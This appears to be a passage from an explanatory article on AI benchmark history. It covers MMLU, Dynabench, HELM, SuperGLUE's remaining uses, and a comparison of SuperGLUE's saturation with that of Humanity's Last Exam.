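MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, whereas SuperGLUE had excluded tasks that needed professional knowledge. Stanford HAI's 2023 report presents MMLU as an answer to the criticism that GLUE and SuperGLUE don't test whether a model can apply what it has learned across different domains. MMLU also dropped fine-tuning. A model sees the questions with a few solved examples or none, so the score is for one general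 model rather than eight copies, each specialised for a SuperGLUE task.

Like SuperGLUE, MMLU reports a single average score, and it saturated too. The best score was 75.2% in 2022. By 2026 Stanford HAI listed both as benchmarks on which AI had reached the human level. MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, has over 12,000 questions with ten options each. In early 2026 its 15 best models scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, a range about twice as wide as that of SuperGLUE's top ten in October 2022.

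Facebook researchers tried to avoid saturation altogether with Dynabench, a website they launched in 2020. On the site, people write questions while a current model tries to answer them. A question enters the dataset if the model gets it wrong and other people confirm the right answer. The process repeats when a better model arrives, so the test gets harder as models improve. Amanpreet Singh worked on both Dynabench and SuperGLUE.

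Bowman and Dahl objected to this approach, as they did to adversarial filtering, because choosing questions that models fail guarantees low scores but obscures the ability that the benchmark should measure. But SuperGLUE's quick saturation supports Dynabench's approach, because a fixed test also measures nothing new once the best models have mastered it.

Bowman and Dahl proposed four requirements for a benchmark instead:

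- A good score should imply that a system handles the task well in general.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large enough to detect the differences that matter.
- It should discourage harmful social bias.

SuperGLUE does poorly on at least three of these criteria. WiC and MultiRC have many doubtful labels, and the benchmark's bias test doesn't count toward the overall score. SuperGLUE is also too small to separate the close scores at the top of the leaderboard. If two systems scored 91.3 and 91.2 on a single large test and shared 90% of their errors, the test would need about 70,000 items for the difference to equal two standard errors. SuperGLUE's eight tests have about 20,300 items in total. A test that large with carefully checked labels would be expensive, which may be why few benchmark developers have followed the advice.

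Stanford researchers moved away from the single score in November 2022, a month after Vega v2's record. Their Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) reports accuracy alongside six other measures: calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Its main results therefore include bias, which SuperGLUE measured but left out of the score, and efficiency, which the 2020 contest added. HELM tests models on BoolQ and on the edited questions that Gardner and colleagues wrote for it. It also uses QuAC, a set of question-answering dialogues that the SuperGLUE team had rejected because of its format.

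The drawback of this approach is that measuring models in seven ways on many tasks doesn't produce an obvious winner. People easily repeat a single score, as they did with 89.8 and 91.3, and a company is unlikely to announce that its model has mixed results on seven measures.

### Tasks that are still in use

The datasets have outlived the contest. Software for testing language models still includes them, and researchers use them for three main purposes.

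One use of SuperGLUE is to compare efficient ways of adapting large models. Recent papers on fine-tuning with less memory, and on adding a single trained vector to a model, use some of its tasks. Saturation matters less here, because the models are often small and the aim is to find which method loses the least performance. But researchers usually test on the public development sets, which are very small for CB and COPA.

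Developers also use SuperGLUE tasks to describe small general models. The 2025 model card for Google's Gemma 3, a family of models that people can run on their own computers, includes BoolQ results. BoolQ has probably lasted better than the other seven tasks because it has 3,270 development questions with public answers, a model can answer yes or no without special formatting, and the questions come from people who wanted to know the answers.

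Researchers also study single tasks to learn how language models handle them. The 2026 paper on WiC that found many disputable labels is an example, and arguably the best use of the old data. WiC is still interesting because people disagree about its labels, but that also makes it a poor way to rank systems.

ReCoRD, by far the largest dataset in SuperGLUE, appears less often, probably because its answers take extra work to score.

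### SuperGLUE and Humanity's Last Exam

Stanford HAI's 2026 report states that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. One of its main examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The exam came out in January 2025, and the best score in Stanford HAI's 2025 report was 8.8%. Leading models then gained 30 percentage points in a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

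| | SuperGLUE | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2019 | January 2025 |
| Best score at the start | 71.5 | 8.8 |
| Best score about 22 months after release | 90.3 | 74.2 (with tools) |
| Share of the distance to 100 covered | 66% | 72% |

By this measure, the room for improvement shrank at a similar rate on both benchmarks, but SuperGLUE's was nearly gone much sooner. T5 had closed 62% of the gap to 100 after only five months, and the rest was mostly due to doubtful labels and a few hard tasks. Humanity's Last Exam still had about 26 points left after 22 months, though errors in its answer key may make some of them unreachable too. This comparison does not support the idea that benchmarks saturate faster than they used to.

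Models now have to learn much more in that time. SuperGLUE's team chose tasks on which BERT scored about 18 points below ordinary crowdworkers. Humanity's Last Exam contains only expert-level questions that leading models had failed. A gain of 65 points on such questions represents far more progress than a gain of 19 points on SuperGLUE, although part of the first few points may come from the filtering, since a model can by luck correctly answer a question it failed before.

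The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026, in "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5", that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. SuperGLUE never had a comparable revision, and the disputed answers in WiC and MultiRC still count against any system that reads the text more carefully than the people who labelled it.
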